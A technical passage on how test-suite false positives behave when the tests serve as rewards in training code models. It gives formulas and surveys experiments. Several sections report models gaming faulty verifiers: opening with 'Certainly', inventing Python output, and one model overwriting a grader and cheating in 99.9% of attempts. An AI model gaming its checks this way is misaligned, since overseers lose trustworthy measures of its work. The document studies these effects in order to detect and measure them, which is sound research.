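### The pool's mistakes and the model's mistakes

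For a single task, let $A(y)$ be 1 if the suite accepts program $y$ and 0 if it rejects it. Let $Q(y)$ be the share of program $y$ among the wrong programs in the pool, and $M(y)$ its share among the wrong programs that the model writes. Then

$$f_{\text{pool}}=\sum_{y\ \text{wrong}}Q(y)\,A(y) \qquad\qquad f_{\text{model}}=\sum_{y\ \text{wrong}}M(y)\,A(y)$$

The pool's rate and the model's rate both average how often the tests accept each mistake, and they differ only in how much weight each mistake gets. If replacing 5% of the model's mistakes with others would make its mix identical to the pool's, the two rates differ by at most 5 percentage points. If the two mixes have no mistakes in common, the pool's rate puts no limit on the model's.

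Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, measured how the false-positive rate of HumanEval's tests varies with the model that wrote the programs, using the larger HumanEval+ suite as the ground truth. The original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, an early open chat model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. Across 17 models, the false-positive rate rose with the model's accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.97). This supports the earlier suggestion that stronger models' mistakes are harder to catch.

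The 31% may be too high, because HumanEval+ rejects some correct programs, and these errors inflate the rate more for a model that writes few incorrect ones. But the gap is twentyfold, and Iyengar found the same pattern on MBPP and CodeContests, so a pool from a weak model gives a poor estimate of how often tests accept a strong model's incorrect programs.

### What a pass-or-fail reward does to the mix

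The simplest account of training gives each program a reward $R(y)$ of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails, and penalizes the policy for moving away from the starting model. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. If $P_0(y)$ is the starting model's probability of writing program $y$, training looks for the policy $P$ that maximizes

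$$\sum_y P(y)\,R(y)\;-\;\beta\sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{P_0(y)}$$

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The solution is

$$P^*(y)=\frac{P_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, substitute $P^*$ into the first expression, which then becomes β log *Z* minus β times the KL divergence between $P$ and $P^*$. The divergence is never negative, so the best policy is the one that makes it zero, which is $P^*$ itself.

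Every accepted program has the same reward, so this formula multiplies all their probabilities by the same factor. Their total probability rises, but the ratio between any two of them stays the same. For example, if the starting model wrote a certain correct program twice as often as a certain accepted wrong one, the trained model does too. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) therefore describes training at this optimum as a filter.

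As the penalty shrinks towards zero, the rejected programs disappear. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, prove that the policy then approaches the starting model restricted to the programs that pass. If *f* is the false-positive rate on the starting model's output, the rate on the trained policy's output is

$$f_\beta=\frac{f\,e^{1/\beta}}{f\,e^{1/\beta}+1-f}$$

This approaches 100% for any starting rate above zero. The table applies the formula to two tasks whose tests accept every correct program and, at the start, 1% of the wrong ones.

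| Penalty β | False-positive rate on the policy's output | Wrong output, task first solved half the time | Wrong output, task first solved once in 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1% | 50% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 27% | 99.7% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 1.6% | 94% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 1.0% | 91% |
| Approaching 0 | 100% | 1.0% | 91% |

The 100% describes only the wrong programs that remain after training. On the first task, training cuts wrong programs from 50% of the output to 1%, and all of that 1% passes because training has removed everything that fails. On the second task, 1,000 attempts by the starting model contain one correct program and about ten accepted wrong ones. Training keeps that ratio, so 91% of the final output is wrong. The last row is the starting model's false discovery rate, which the base-rate formula gives directly.

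### Several tasks at once

An average over tasks, measured before training, can understate the share of accepted programs that will be wrong after training. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at each of the two tasks in the table. Before training, the tests accept 501 correct programs and about 15 wrong ones, so 2.9% of the accepted programs are wrong. If training continues until the model passes every time on both tasks, about 46% of its output is wrong. The ratio of wrong to correct programs among those accepted is the same within each task as before, but the harder task now supplies half of the accepted programs, up from very few. In a small multiplication task, Li, Pandey and Chen calculate that this effect alone adds 5.7 percentage points to the share of accepted answers that are wrong.

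How the false-positive rate varies across tasks also matters. Suppose the model solves each of 100 tasks once in 1,000 tries. If the tests for every task accept 1% of wrong programs, 91% of the final output is wrong. If the tests for one task accept every wrong program and those for the other 99 accept none, the mean false-positive rate is still 1%, but only about 1% of the final output is wrong, because the model can earn the reward on the other 99 tasks only by solving them.

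### How real training departs from the filter

Actual training takes many small steps, often with little or no KL penalty, so the ratio between the probabilities of two accepted programs can change. On a single task, the more common program becomes even more common relative to the other. Li, Pandey and Chen show that the logarithm of the ratio changes at a rate proportional to the difference in the two probabilities, multiplied by the share of attempts that fail. Training therefore favours the correct solution if a model writes it 20% of the time and an accepted wrong one 2% of the time, but favours the wrong one if those figures are reversed.

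Tasks also affect each other because the model uses the same weights for all of them. Suppose a model often writes code that fails on empty lists. Tasks whose tests include no empty list can reinforce this habit, while tasks whose tests include one discourage it. As a rough rule, the habit grows if programs with it pass more often than the model's programs do overall. If programs with the habit pass 70% of the time, the habit would grow while the model's overall pass rate is 40% and shrink once that rate reaches 85%. The suite's overall false-positive rate doesn't appear in the rule. The derivation assumes the same pass rate on every task and leaves out other ways that tasks influence each other, so the rule suggests the direction of the change but can't predict its size.

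### Programs too rare for the pool

A fixed pool may not contain a wrong program that training later finds. Suppose a model writes a particular wrong program that the tests accept once in 1,000 tries. A pool of 100 of the model's programs will lack it with probability 0.999^100, or about 90%. A training run that attempts the task 3,200 times, such as 32 attempts on each of 100 visits, will produce it at least once with probability 1 − 0.999^3200, or about 96%, even if training doesn't change the model's chance of writing the program before it first appears.

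An incorrect program that passes the tests even once can have a large effect on training, because common training methods score each program against the others in its group. One such method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), uses a formula that Gupta and Joshi give: subtract the group's mean reward from each program's reward, then divide by the group's standard deviation. If one program in a group of 32 passes, it scores about +5.6 and the others −0.18 each. If half of them pass, each passing program scores only +1. Training therefore reinforces a lone success on a hard task much more strongly than a routine one, whether or not the program is correct.

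How common a wrong program that passes the tests becomes depends on how often the model already solves the task. Under the filter formula, a wrong program with a starting probability of 1 in 1,000 ends up as 0.2% of the output if the model solves the task half the time, and 91% if it solves the task once in 10,000 tries.

*Large Language Monkeys* shows how rare passing programs can be. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, solved 0.02% of CodeContests problems with one attempt each and 7.1% with 10,000. At the single-attempt rate, 100 attempts could have solved at most 2% of the problems. The figures rely on the benchmark's own tests, so some of the passing programs may be wrong.

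A pool that covers many tasks will include some of these programs. Suppose 1,000 tasks each have one wrong program that the tests accept and that the model writes once in 1,000 tries. Pools of 100 programs per task would include it for about 95 tasks, while training would reach it for about 960. The pool would show that the problem exists but miss it on most of the affected tasks. A Good–Turing estimate can indicate how much the pool has missed, but only while the model keeps writing the same mix of programs.

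### Random errors and repeatable errors

Theory gives a much more reassuring answer if errors are random. Rad and colleagues treat each verdict as a fresh draw, in which a correct program passes with probability *t* and a wrong one with probability *f*. The average rewards are then *t* and *f*, and the filter formula multiplies the odds of a correct program over a wrong one by

$$e^{(t-f)/\beta}=e^{J/\beta}$$

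where *J* is Youden's index. As long as *J* is positive, wrong programs die out as the penalty shrinks. With *t* = 100%, *f* = 1% and β = 0.1, a task first solved once in 1,000 tries ends with 4.8% wrong output. With fixed verdicts and the same rates, the figure in the table was 91%.

For training in small steps, Rad and colleagues derive how fast the wrong output shrinks. If *q* is the share of output that is wrong, η the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards, then in the simplest case

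$$\frac{dq}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,q^2(1-q)^2$$

where the *t* in *dt* stands for time. Wrong output falls if *J* is positive, stays the same if *J* is zero and grows if *J* is negative. With *J* = 0.5, training takes roughly twice as many steps as it would with perfect tests, but reaches the same end. So a suite that accepted 45% of wrong programs and 95% of correct ones could still, in theory, train a model to perfection. The exception is a task where the model never writes a correct program, because training then has nothing to reinforce.

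*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random noise, which depends only on whether an answer is correct, from systematic errors, which depend on the answer itself or the question. Test suites rarely make random errors, and a policy can learn to trigger or avoid systematic ones. For example, the program that checks for 5, 5 and 7 by testing whether three numbers add up to 17 passes the four tests described earlier on every run. It always earns the same reward as a correct program, so *J* between those two programs is zero, even if *J* for the whole suite is 0.94. The overall *J* averages wrong programs that always fail with wrong programs that always pass, but training rewards only the ones that pass.

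Some errors vary from run to run, such as those caused by unstable tests or by programs that finish close to the time limit. Drawing new random inputs for each attempt would also make a suite's errors less repeatable. A program that gives a wrong answer on 1% of inputs passes 100 fresh random tests about 37% of the time, so its average reward is lower than a correct program's. But if the input generator never produces a case that triggers the bug, the program passes every time.

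### Choosing among many samples

Selection can find the same weaknesses without any training. A user can ask a model for program after program and keep the first one that passes. If the model is correct with probability π on each attempt, an attempt is both correct and accepted with probability $a=t\pi$, and accepted at all with probability $s=t\pi+f(1-\pi)$. Iyengar gives the chance of ending up with a correct program after at most *N* attempts:

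$$S_N=\frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right)$$

The first factor is the precision, and the result can't exceed it however many attempts are made. The second is the chance that at least one attempt passes. The table shows the harder of the two earlier tasks, with π = 0.1%, *f* = 1% and *t* = 100%.

| Attempts allowed | Ends with a correct program | Ends with a wrong program | Correct, if the tests were perfect |
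|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 6.1% | 61% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 9.1% | 91% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 9.1% | 91% | almost 100% |

With ten attempts, the user finds a correct program about as often as with perfect tests. With 1,000, the user usually gets a wrong program. The final rate of 91% matches the result of training without a penalty, because both methods draw from the same accepted programs. Sampling needs an average of 91 attempts to get an accepted program, while the trained model writes one on its first attempt.

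*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) estimated this ceiling for real models. It used HumanEval's original tests to select programs and HumanEval+ to judge them, with at least 200 programs per task from each model. For several weaker models, accuracy with unlimited attempts was below GPT-4o's accuracy with one attempt. Poor tests on some tasks caused most of the effect.

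Extra attempts can do harm. The model solves the easy tasks within a few attempts, so programs that pass on later attempts come mostly from hard tasks, where wrong programs are more common. Stroebl and colleagues gave one point for each correct program and subtracted four for each wrong one. With this scoring, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models they plotted. The right penalty depends on how the programs will be used. For some models, the share of wrong programs also grew much more slowly with the number of attempts.

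Stroebl and colleagues conclude that weaker models produce more false positives, while Iyengar reports higher rates for stronger models on the same benchmark and presents them as a replication. Both results can hold because Stroebl and colleagues measure the false discovery rate, which is the share of accepted programs that are wrong, and Iyengar measures the false-positive rate, which is the share of wrong programs that are accepted. Suppose a weak model writes 10 correct programs in 1,000 and the tests accept 1.5% of the rest. Then about 60% of its accepted programs are wrong. If a strong model writes 900 correct programs in 1,000 and the tests accept 31% of the rest, only 3.3% of its accepted programs are wrong.

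Accuracy after a few attempts isn't enough to predict the accuracy approached with many. Dorner and colleagues prove this for checkers that score each answer and accept those above an adjustable threshold. A test suite could work this way by using the share of tests passed as the score. Early gains depend on which answers pass a lenient threshold, while final accuracy depends on which pass the strictest one. Without further assumptions, the same early results are compatible with a final accuracy of 0% or 100%. On one mathematics question, selecting answers with different language-model judges gave nearly the same accuracy with up to three samples, but very different accuracy with more.

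A suite that requires every test to pass has only one threshold, so its two error rates and the model's success rate determine the ceiling. But if a suite accepts none of 100 wrong programs, its false-positive rate could be as high as about 3%, by the rule of three. For a task that the model solves once in 1,000 tries, the ceiling could then be anywhere from about 3% to 100%.

### When the pool overstates the danger

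A pool can also contain accepted mistakes that the model never makes. Suppose a suite accepts 10% of the wrong programs in a pool of human submissions, and all the accepted ones are wrong because they are too slow. If the model's mistakes always produce wrong answers instead, the suite may reject them all. The same can happen with pools of artificial faults or deliberate attacks. A language model gives almost any program some tiny probability, but a program it writes once in a million tries has only a 0.3% chance of appearing in 3,200 attempts.

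A high false-positive rate does little harm on a task the model can already solve. If the model is right 90% of the time and the suite accepts 20% of its wrong programs, filtering reduces the share of wrong programs from 10% to 2.2%, according to the filter formula. A strong penalty or a short training run also gives the model less opportunity to exploit the tests, though it also limits how much the model improves at writing correct programs.

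Training may do better than the filter when the correct solution is the most common accepted program, or when the tests for other tasks reject the same bad habit. Egashira and colleagues likewise found that wrongly rewarded behaviour became less common if it was rare at the start and usually occurred alongside wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi suspect that checks on fixed outputs more often understate the danger, but say nobody had yet measured this directly during reinforcement learning.

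## What training experiments have found

Researchers can check whether training produces more false positives than an earlier measurement predicts. They use a test suite to reward a model during training, judge its programs with better tests and compare the two figures. The figures almost matched in the most direct experiment with a real suite, but experiments with artificial graders show that they can differ greatly.

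### The same tasks with weak and strong tests

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* trained two copies of a small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, on the same 250 MBPP tasks. One copy was rewarded for passing the original tests, about three per task, and the other for passing only the extra tests from MBPP+, about 105 per task. Everything else was the same. The study trained each copy for 400 steps and repeated the comparison with five random seeds.

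Before training, the study sampled 16 programs per task from the model and ran both sets of tests on them. Of the programs that passed the original tests, 15.3% failed the extra ones. During training this share barely moved, from 14.5% in the first quarter of the run to 15.2% in the last. The earlier measurement had therefore predicted the total well. (Gupta and Joshi quote the 15.3% as a share of wrong programs, but the study's definition of leakiness makes it a share of accepted ones.)

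The audit also predicted which tasks would have the most false positives. The rank correlation between a task's leakiness before training and its share of false positives during training was 0.80, where 1 would mean an identical ranking. Controlling for task difficulty lowered it only to 0.79. On the 77 tasks the audit had flagged, 45.9% of the rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the other 173. The audit's 16 programs per task were too few to find every gap. Training produced false positives on 74 tasks that had looked clean in the audit, but these added almost nothing to the total.

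The copy trained on the original tests earned 8.37 percentage points more reward. On 292 tasks held out of training, it scored only 0.20 points lower than the other copy, with a 90% interval from 0.42 points higher to 0.74 points lower. The study's preset threshold was 1.5 points, below which a drop counted as acceptable. Both copies improved on the starting model by 2.3 to 2.9 points on the held-out MBPP tasks. So the weak tests inflated the training reward without doing much measurable harm to the model.

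The published figures also allow a rough estimate of the false-positive rate during training. About 50% of the programs passed both sets of tests, and another 8.8% passed only the original ones. If passing both sets counts as correct, the original tests accepted 8.8 of every 50 wrong programs, or about 18%. The study's review confirmed 47.57% of these false positives as wrong, and counting only those lowers the rate to about 9%.

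### Why the errors did not grow

Training could have made false positives more common. In 11.9% of the groups with at least one passing program, every passing program was a false positive, so the training step reinforced only false positives. Yet the study found no increase in them, even when it counted only the programs it had judged to be really wrong.

The likely explanation is that the model was already making these mistakes. The study picked 11 persistent errors, sampled new programs from the models as they were before training, and kept those that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. For 9 of the 11 errors, the characteristic wrong output was at least as common in this group as after training. This fits the account of training as a filter. The model also had not converged on a single trick. On the task with the most persistent errors, all 55 confirmed wrong programs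 were different.

Two other small models, from DeepSeek and Meta, gave similar results over 400 steps, and neither showed growth in new 800-step runs. The DeepSeek result is more convincing, because the runs with Meta's Llama model would have missed a rise of about four percentage points 63% of the time.

All three models have only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and the tasks need only short functions. The reported counts imply 16 programs per training step, or about 26 per task over 400 steps, which is not many more than the 16 in the audit. The models therefore had few chances during training to write a wrong program too rare for the audit to find.

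The 0.20-point difference is also hard to interpret, because the extra tests reject some correct programs. The copy trained on the extra tests therefore got no reward for some correct programs, which may have offset part of the benefit of catching more errors. On the 47 held-out tasks whose original tests had known gaps, the copy trained on the original tests did 1.6 points worse, which is slight evidence that training on those tests did harm. But five tasks accounted for 60% of that difference, and with the DeepSeek model, the copy trained on the original tests did better.

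### One wrong answer accepted on many tasks

In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen used a model so small that they could calculate the exact probability of every answer. It has about 100,000 parameters and gives two-digit answers to 64 multiplication questions, from 2 × 2 to 9 × 9. For each question, the verifier accepts the right answer and one of the 99 wrong ones, so its false-positive rate is fixed. The researchers varied only how many questions shared the same accepted wrong answer.

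Before training, 12.8% of the rewarded answers were wrong. With training, this share fell to 2.5% when each question had its own accepted wrong answer, and rose to 16.0% on average when all 64 questions accepted the same wrong answer. The model's accuracy rose from 44% to 97% in the first case and to 84% in the second.

The difference arises from the shared weights described earlier. Questions that accept "07" make it more likely everywhere, and questions that reject it make it less likely. In a simplified case, the balance between the two is

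$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_{\text{wrong}}}{p_{\text{right}}}\approx \kappa\,p_{\text{wrong}}\,(u-V)$$

where $p_{\text{wrong}}$ and $p_{\text{right}}$ are the probabilities of the wrong and right answers, κ is how strongly a change on one question carries over to another, *u* is the share of questions that accept the wrong answer, and *V* is the share of all the model's answers that pass. If half of the answers pass, a wrong answer accepted on one question in 64 loses ground, because *u* − *V* is about −0.48. One accepted everywhere gains ground, because *u* − *V* is 0.5.

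To test this explanation, the researchers gave each question its own copy of the network, so that training on one question could not affect another. The effect of sharing a wrong answer then almost disappeared. This is strong evidence for the mechanism, although effects missing from the formula were about as large as the one it describes.

The rise to 16.0% is less certain than the fall to 2.5%. The ten runs behind it ended between 2% and 56%, and their median of 11% was below the starting value. The result also depended on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. At a rate about three times higher, the share of the wrong answer accepted on every question rose by an average of 60 percentage points, with increases in all ten runs. At the two highest rates, even wrong answers accepted on only one question became more common. Accepting the same wrong answer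 across questions made the outcome worse at every learning rate where training worked properly, but whether errors grew or shrank depended on the rate.

Li, Pandey and Chen also compared two repairs to a verifier that had both kinds of gap. One repair removed the wrong answer accepted everywhere, and the other removed the same number of wrong answers scattered across questions, so the two repairs would look equal by error count. After training, accuracy was 98.7% with the first repair and 90.9% with the second. At the higher learning rate, the difference was 38 points.

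For a code test suite, this suggests starting with gaps that many tasks share, such as a missing test for empty lists. This inference is tentative because the experiment used two-digit answers and the researchers had taught the model some of the wrong answers before reinforcement learning.

### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Egashira and colleagues trained two larger models, with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, to add and subtract decimal numbers. They deliberately made the verifier accept certain wrong answers, such as those close to the true result or those containing a particular word. Because they knew every correct result, they could calculate the false-positive rate on the model's own answers at each step. When the verifier accepted answers close to the true result, the rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50. Almost every answer then earned the reward, so the model could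 learn little more from training, and its accuracy stalled.

Accuracy depended heavily on which word a faulty verifier accepted. Gupta and Joshi report 85.6% accuracy with a correct verifier, 64.3% with one that accepted any answer containing "Certainly", and 0.6% with one that accepted any answer containing "python". With "Certainly", the model opened with "Certainly!" and then worked through the sum as usual. With "python", it wrote some Python code and made up the output.

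Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with a measure called conditional advantage. They take the answers that contain the word, use a correct verifier to score each one relative to the other answers to the same question, and average the scores. A word that is common at the start and usually accompanies wrong answers leads to collapse, while one that usually accompanies right answers leads to a plateau because the model keeps doing some of the intended task.

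A verifier that accepts fewer wrong answers at the start of training can still produce a worse model. One verifier accepted wrong answers within a certain distance above or below the true result, and another accepted them on only one side. The second accepted fewer wrong answers at the start but produced a less accurate model, possibly because training with it pushed the model's answers too high or too low. Choosing the verifier with the lower rate before training would therefore have meant choosing the worse one.

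Using a correct verifier on every tenth step repaired most of the damage in the cases that had stalled, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it on every second step. In most cases the false-positive rate still rose to 100%, because the model learned to combine the accepted pattern with correct work. Accuracy can therefore be good even when the false-positive rate is very high late in training.

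These errors are artificial, and few real test suites accept every program that contains a certain word. The closest equivalent is a grader that the model can overwrite. In one such experiment, described by Gupta and Joshi, the model Phi-4-mini eventually cheated in 99.9% of its attempts and solved only 1.2% of the problems.

### Better tests for contest problems

Two teams that built better contest tests also trained models on them. The HardTests team (He and colleagues) trained Qwen3-4B on about 5,000 problems, once with the TACO tests and once with HardTests. The CodeContests+ team (Wang and colleagues) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, once with the CodeContests tests and once with CodeContests+. Both teams tested the trained models on LiveCodeBench problems.

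| Model and measure | Before training | Trained with older tests | Trained with newer tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B model, one attempt | 38.5% | 37.0% | 39.4% |
| 4B model, ten attempts | 56.2% | 57.1% | 64.8% |
| 32B model, easy problems | not reported | 95.8% | 96.5% |
| 32B model, medium problems | not reported | 78.6% | 81.2% |
| 32B model, hard problems | not reported | 32.9% | 34.0% |

The newer tests produced the better model in every row, but the differences are small and neither team reports repeat runs or intervals. He et al. used only 105 problems, so the gain with ten attempts comes from eight problems. They also picked the best version of each model from the first 100 steps. In a related experiment on the same problems, they fine-tuned the 4B model on its own solutions, and training on randomly chosen solutions gave a lower score (32.8%) than training only on incorrect ones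 (34.0%). This odd result suggests that a difference of a point or two can arise by chance.

Even if the gains are real, they may not come from fewer false positives. On average, HardTests accepted 92% of the correct programs written by a 7-billion-parameter model, while TACO accepted 79%. The older CodeContests tests rejected correct programs even more often. Wang and colleagues also trained on problems for which their own tests scored at least 90% on both rates, which favours the new tests. These runs show that better tests probably help, but they can't separate the benefit of rejecting wrong programs from the benefit of accepting correct ones.

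### Training on software repositories

Larger experiments on repository tasks appeared in late 2026. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) separated the two kinds of error. They started with SWE-Gym, a training set built from real issues in Python projects, and trained Qwen3.5-9B on sets of 512 tasks, with three seeds for each set.

To measure false positives, the researchers collected 1,854 different patches that the model had written before training and that had passed the tests. They called a patch a false positive only if two language models judged it wrong and a script showed that it broke something both the original code and the reference patch handled correctly. By this standard, at least 26.1% of the accepted patches were wrong, and another 37.3% remained undecided. The standard misses incomplete fixes, which suggests that 26.1% is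 too low. However, when two of the researchers checked 15 of the false positives without seeing the verdicts, one judged 10 of them wrong and the other judged 12 wrong.

The researchers then turned the scripts into 493 new tests for 143 of the tasks. The new tests caught about a quarter of the known false positives, and training with them lowered the reward on those tasks by 13 percentage points. To check whether the models trained with the old and new tests behaved differently, the researchers used the new tests to regrade the patches written during training with the old ones. The reward fell by about as much. Both models were therefore writing roughly the same share of patches that the new tests reject, and the lower reward came from stricter grading.

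Scores on held-out tasks did not change detectably either. This is only weak evidence that false positives are harmless, because about three quarters of the known false positives still earned the reward. The held-out tasks came from SWE-bench, whose tests also accept many wrong patches, so a model that wrote fewer wrong patches would not necessarily score higher. Repeated passes were also rare, with only about 20 attempts per task in each run.

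Fixing the opposite error, where tests reject correct patches, had a clearer benefit. Zhang and colleagues trained models on an audited set of tasks, with the worst cases of this error repaired or removed. The models scored 2.4 points higher on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 points higher on SWE-bench Pro.

By contrast, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Arctic-SWE* that training with stronger tests improved a model's held-out scores, though it lowered the model's apparent success on the training tasks. They examined 17,861 repository tasks, and on 5,351 of them (30%), a plausible wrong patch written from the issue alone earned the full reward. They strengthened tests from this group and trained the smaller Qwen3.5-4B with the old and new versions.

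The two studies' results may differ because Liu and colleagues used tasks already known to have loose tests, while Zhang and colleagues added tests to only 143 of 512 tasks. The difference could also be due to chance, since the *Arctic-SWE* comparison rests on single runs. In both studies, stronger tests lowered the training reward, so a drop in reward after tests are repaired doesn't mean the model has got worse.

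### How the results fit together

In their survey, Gupta and Joshi argue that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. Random errors mostly slow training down. Errors a model can learn to trigger cause plateaus or collapse. Errors it can't exploit do gradual or limited damage, and they put the MBPP result in this group.

That classification explains why Egashira and colleagues saw a collapse while there was almost no harm in the MBPP study, but it partly relies on knowing the outcome. The MBPP models wrote wrong programs and earned rewards for them, but no single mistake earned rewards on every task. A wrong MBPP program usually works on one task, whereas the word "Certainly" worked on every arithmetic question. Li, Pandey and Chen suggest that this difference explains why earlier studies disagree, but they present it as a hypothesis because they have not measured how widely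 real test suites share the same gaps. The small number of attempts per task could also explain the MBPP result, and no experiment here separates the two explanations.

When the survey appeared in October 2026, nobody had directly tested its warning that audits of fixed programs may understate the danger in reinforcement learning. Two of the studies it covers came close to doing so. Egashira and colleagues saw the rate rise to nearly 100%, but they had inserted the errors themselves. The MBPP study used a real test suite and found that the audit had correctly predicted the total. Neither study tested a large model over a long training run on difficult tasks, where the warning matters most.

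Some indirect evidence supports the warning. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier, working without reference answers, that caught 68% of the wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one, so its false-positive rate was 32% for the first and 83% for the second. That comparison used different models rather than following one model through training. The survey's evidence is also narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, and few of the models had more than 32 billion parameters.

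### Measuring the rate during training

Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting a verifier's error rates on the model's own output at both the start and the end of training. Measuring at several points in between shows when a change begins. For a test suite, the procedure could look like this:

1. Before training, set aside a second, stronger set of tests for each task. Never use it for rewards or for choosing which version of the model to keep.
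2. Save a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model, at the start, at regular intervals and at the end.
3. Ask each checkpoint for the same number of programs per task, with the prompt and temperature used in training. Include some tasks that the model has not trained on.
4. Run the reward suite and the hidden tests on every program, and have a person read a sample of those on which they disagree.
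5. Calculate the false-positive rate and the share of accepted programs that are wrong, with intervals based on resampling whole tasks.
6. Plot both against the number of training steps, and mark the rate from the fixed pool as a horizontal line.

Researchers can also save the programs that the model writes during training, as the MBPP study did. This requires no extra generation, but the programs cover only the training tasks. With saved checkpoints, researchers can later sample more programs from a particular point in training.

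Plotting the false-positive rate alone can mislead, since the rate may rise only because the model makes fewer of the mistakes that the tests catch. The example below shows 1,000 programs for one task before training and two possible results after it.

| | Correct and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Wrong and rejected | False-positive rate | Share of accepted programs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
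| Before training | 500 | 10 | 490 | 2% | 2% |
| After: same mix of accepted programs | 900 | 18 | 82 | 18% | 2% |
| After: accepted errors have multiplied | 800 | 150 | 50 | 75% | 16% |

In the middle row, the false-positive rate is nine times as high as before, but there is still one accepted wrong program for every 50 correct ones. Training has filtered out programs that the tests reject without raising the share of wrong programs among those accepted. In the last row, accepted wrong programs have also become more common relative to correct ones, which suggests that training is amplifying a gap in the tests. With many tasks, it is best to calculate the last column for each task and then average, because pooling easy and hard tasks distorts the result.

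Repeating the runs with several seeds is as important as sampling many programs. The ten runs on the shared multiplication error ended between 2% and 56%, so a single run could have been misleading.

The hidden tests also need checking as training continues. They may miss a new kind of mistake that the original suite also accepts, and then the plot stays flat while the real rate rises. They may also reject correct programs, as the MBPP+ tests did, and the number they wrongly reject can change as the model improves. For both reasons, the sample that people read should include programs from late checkpoints that pass both sets of tests.
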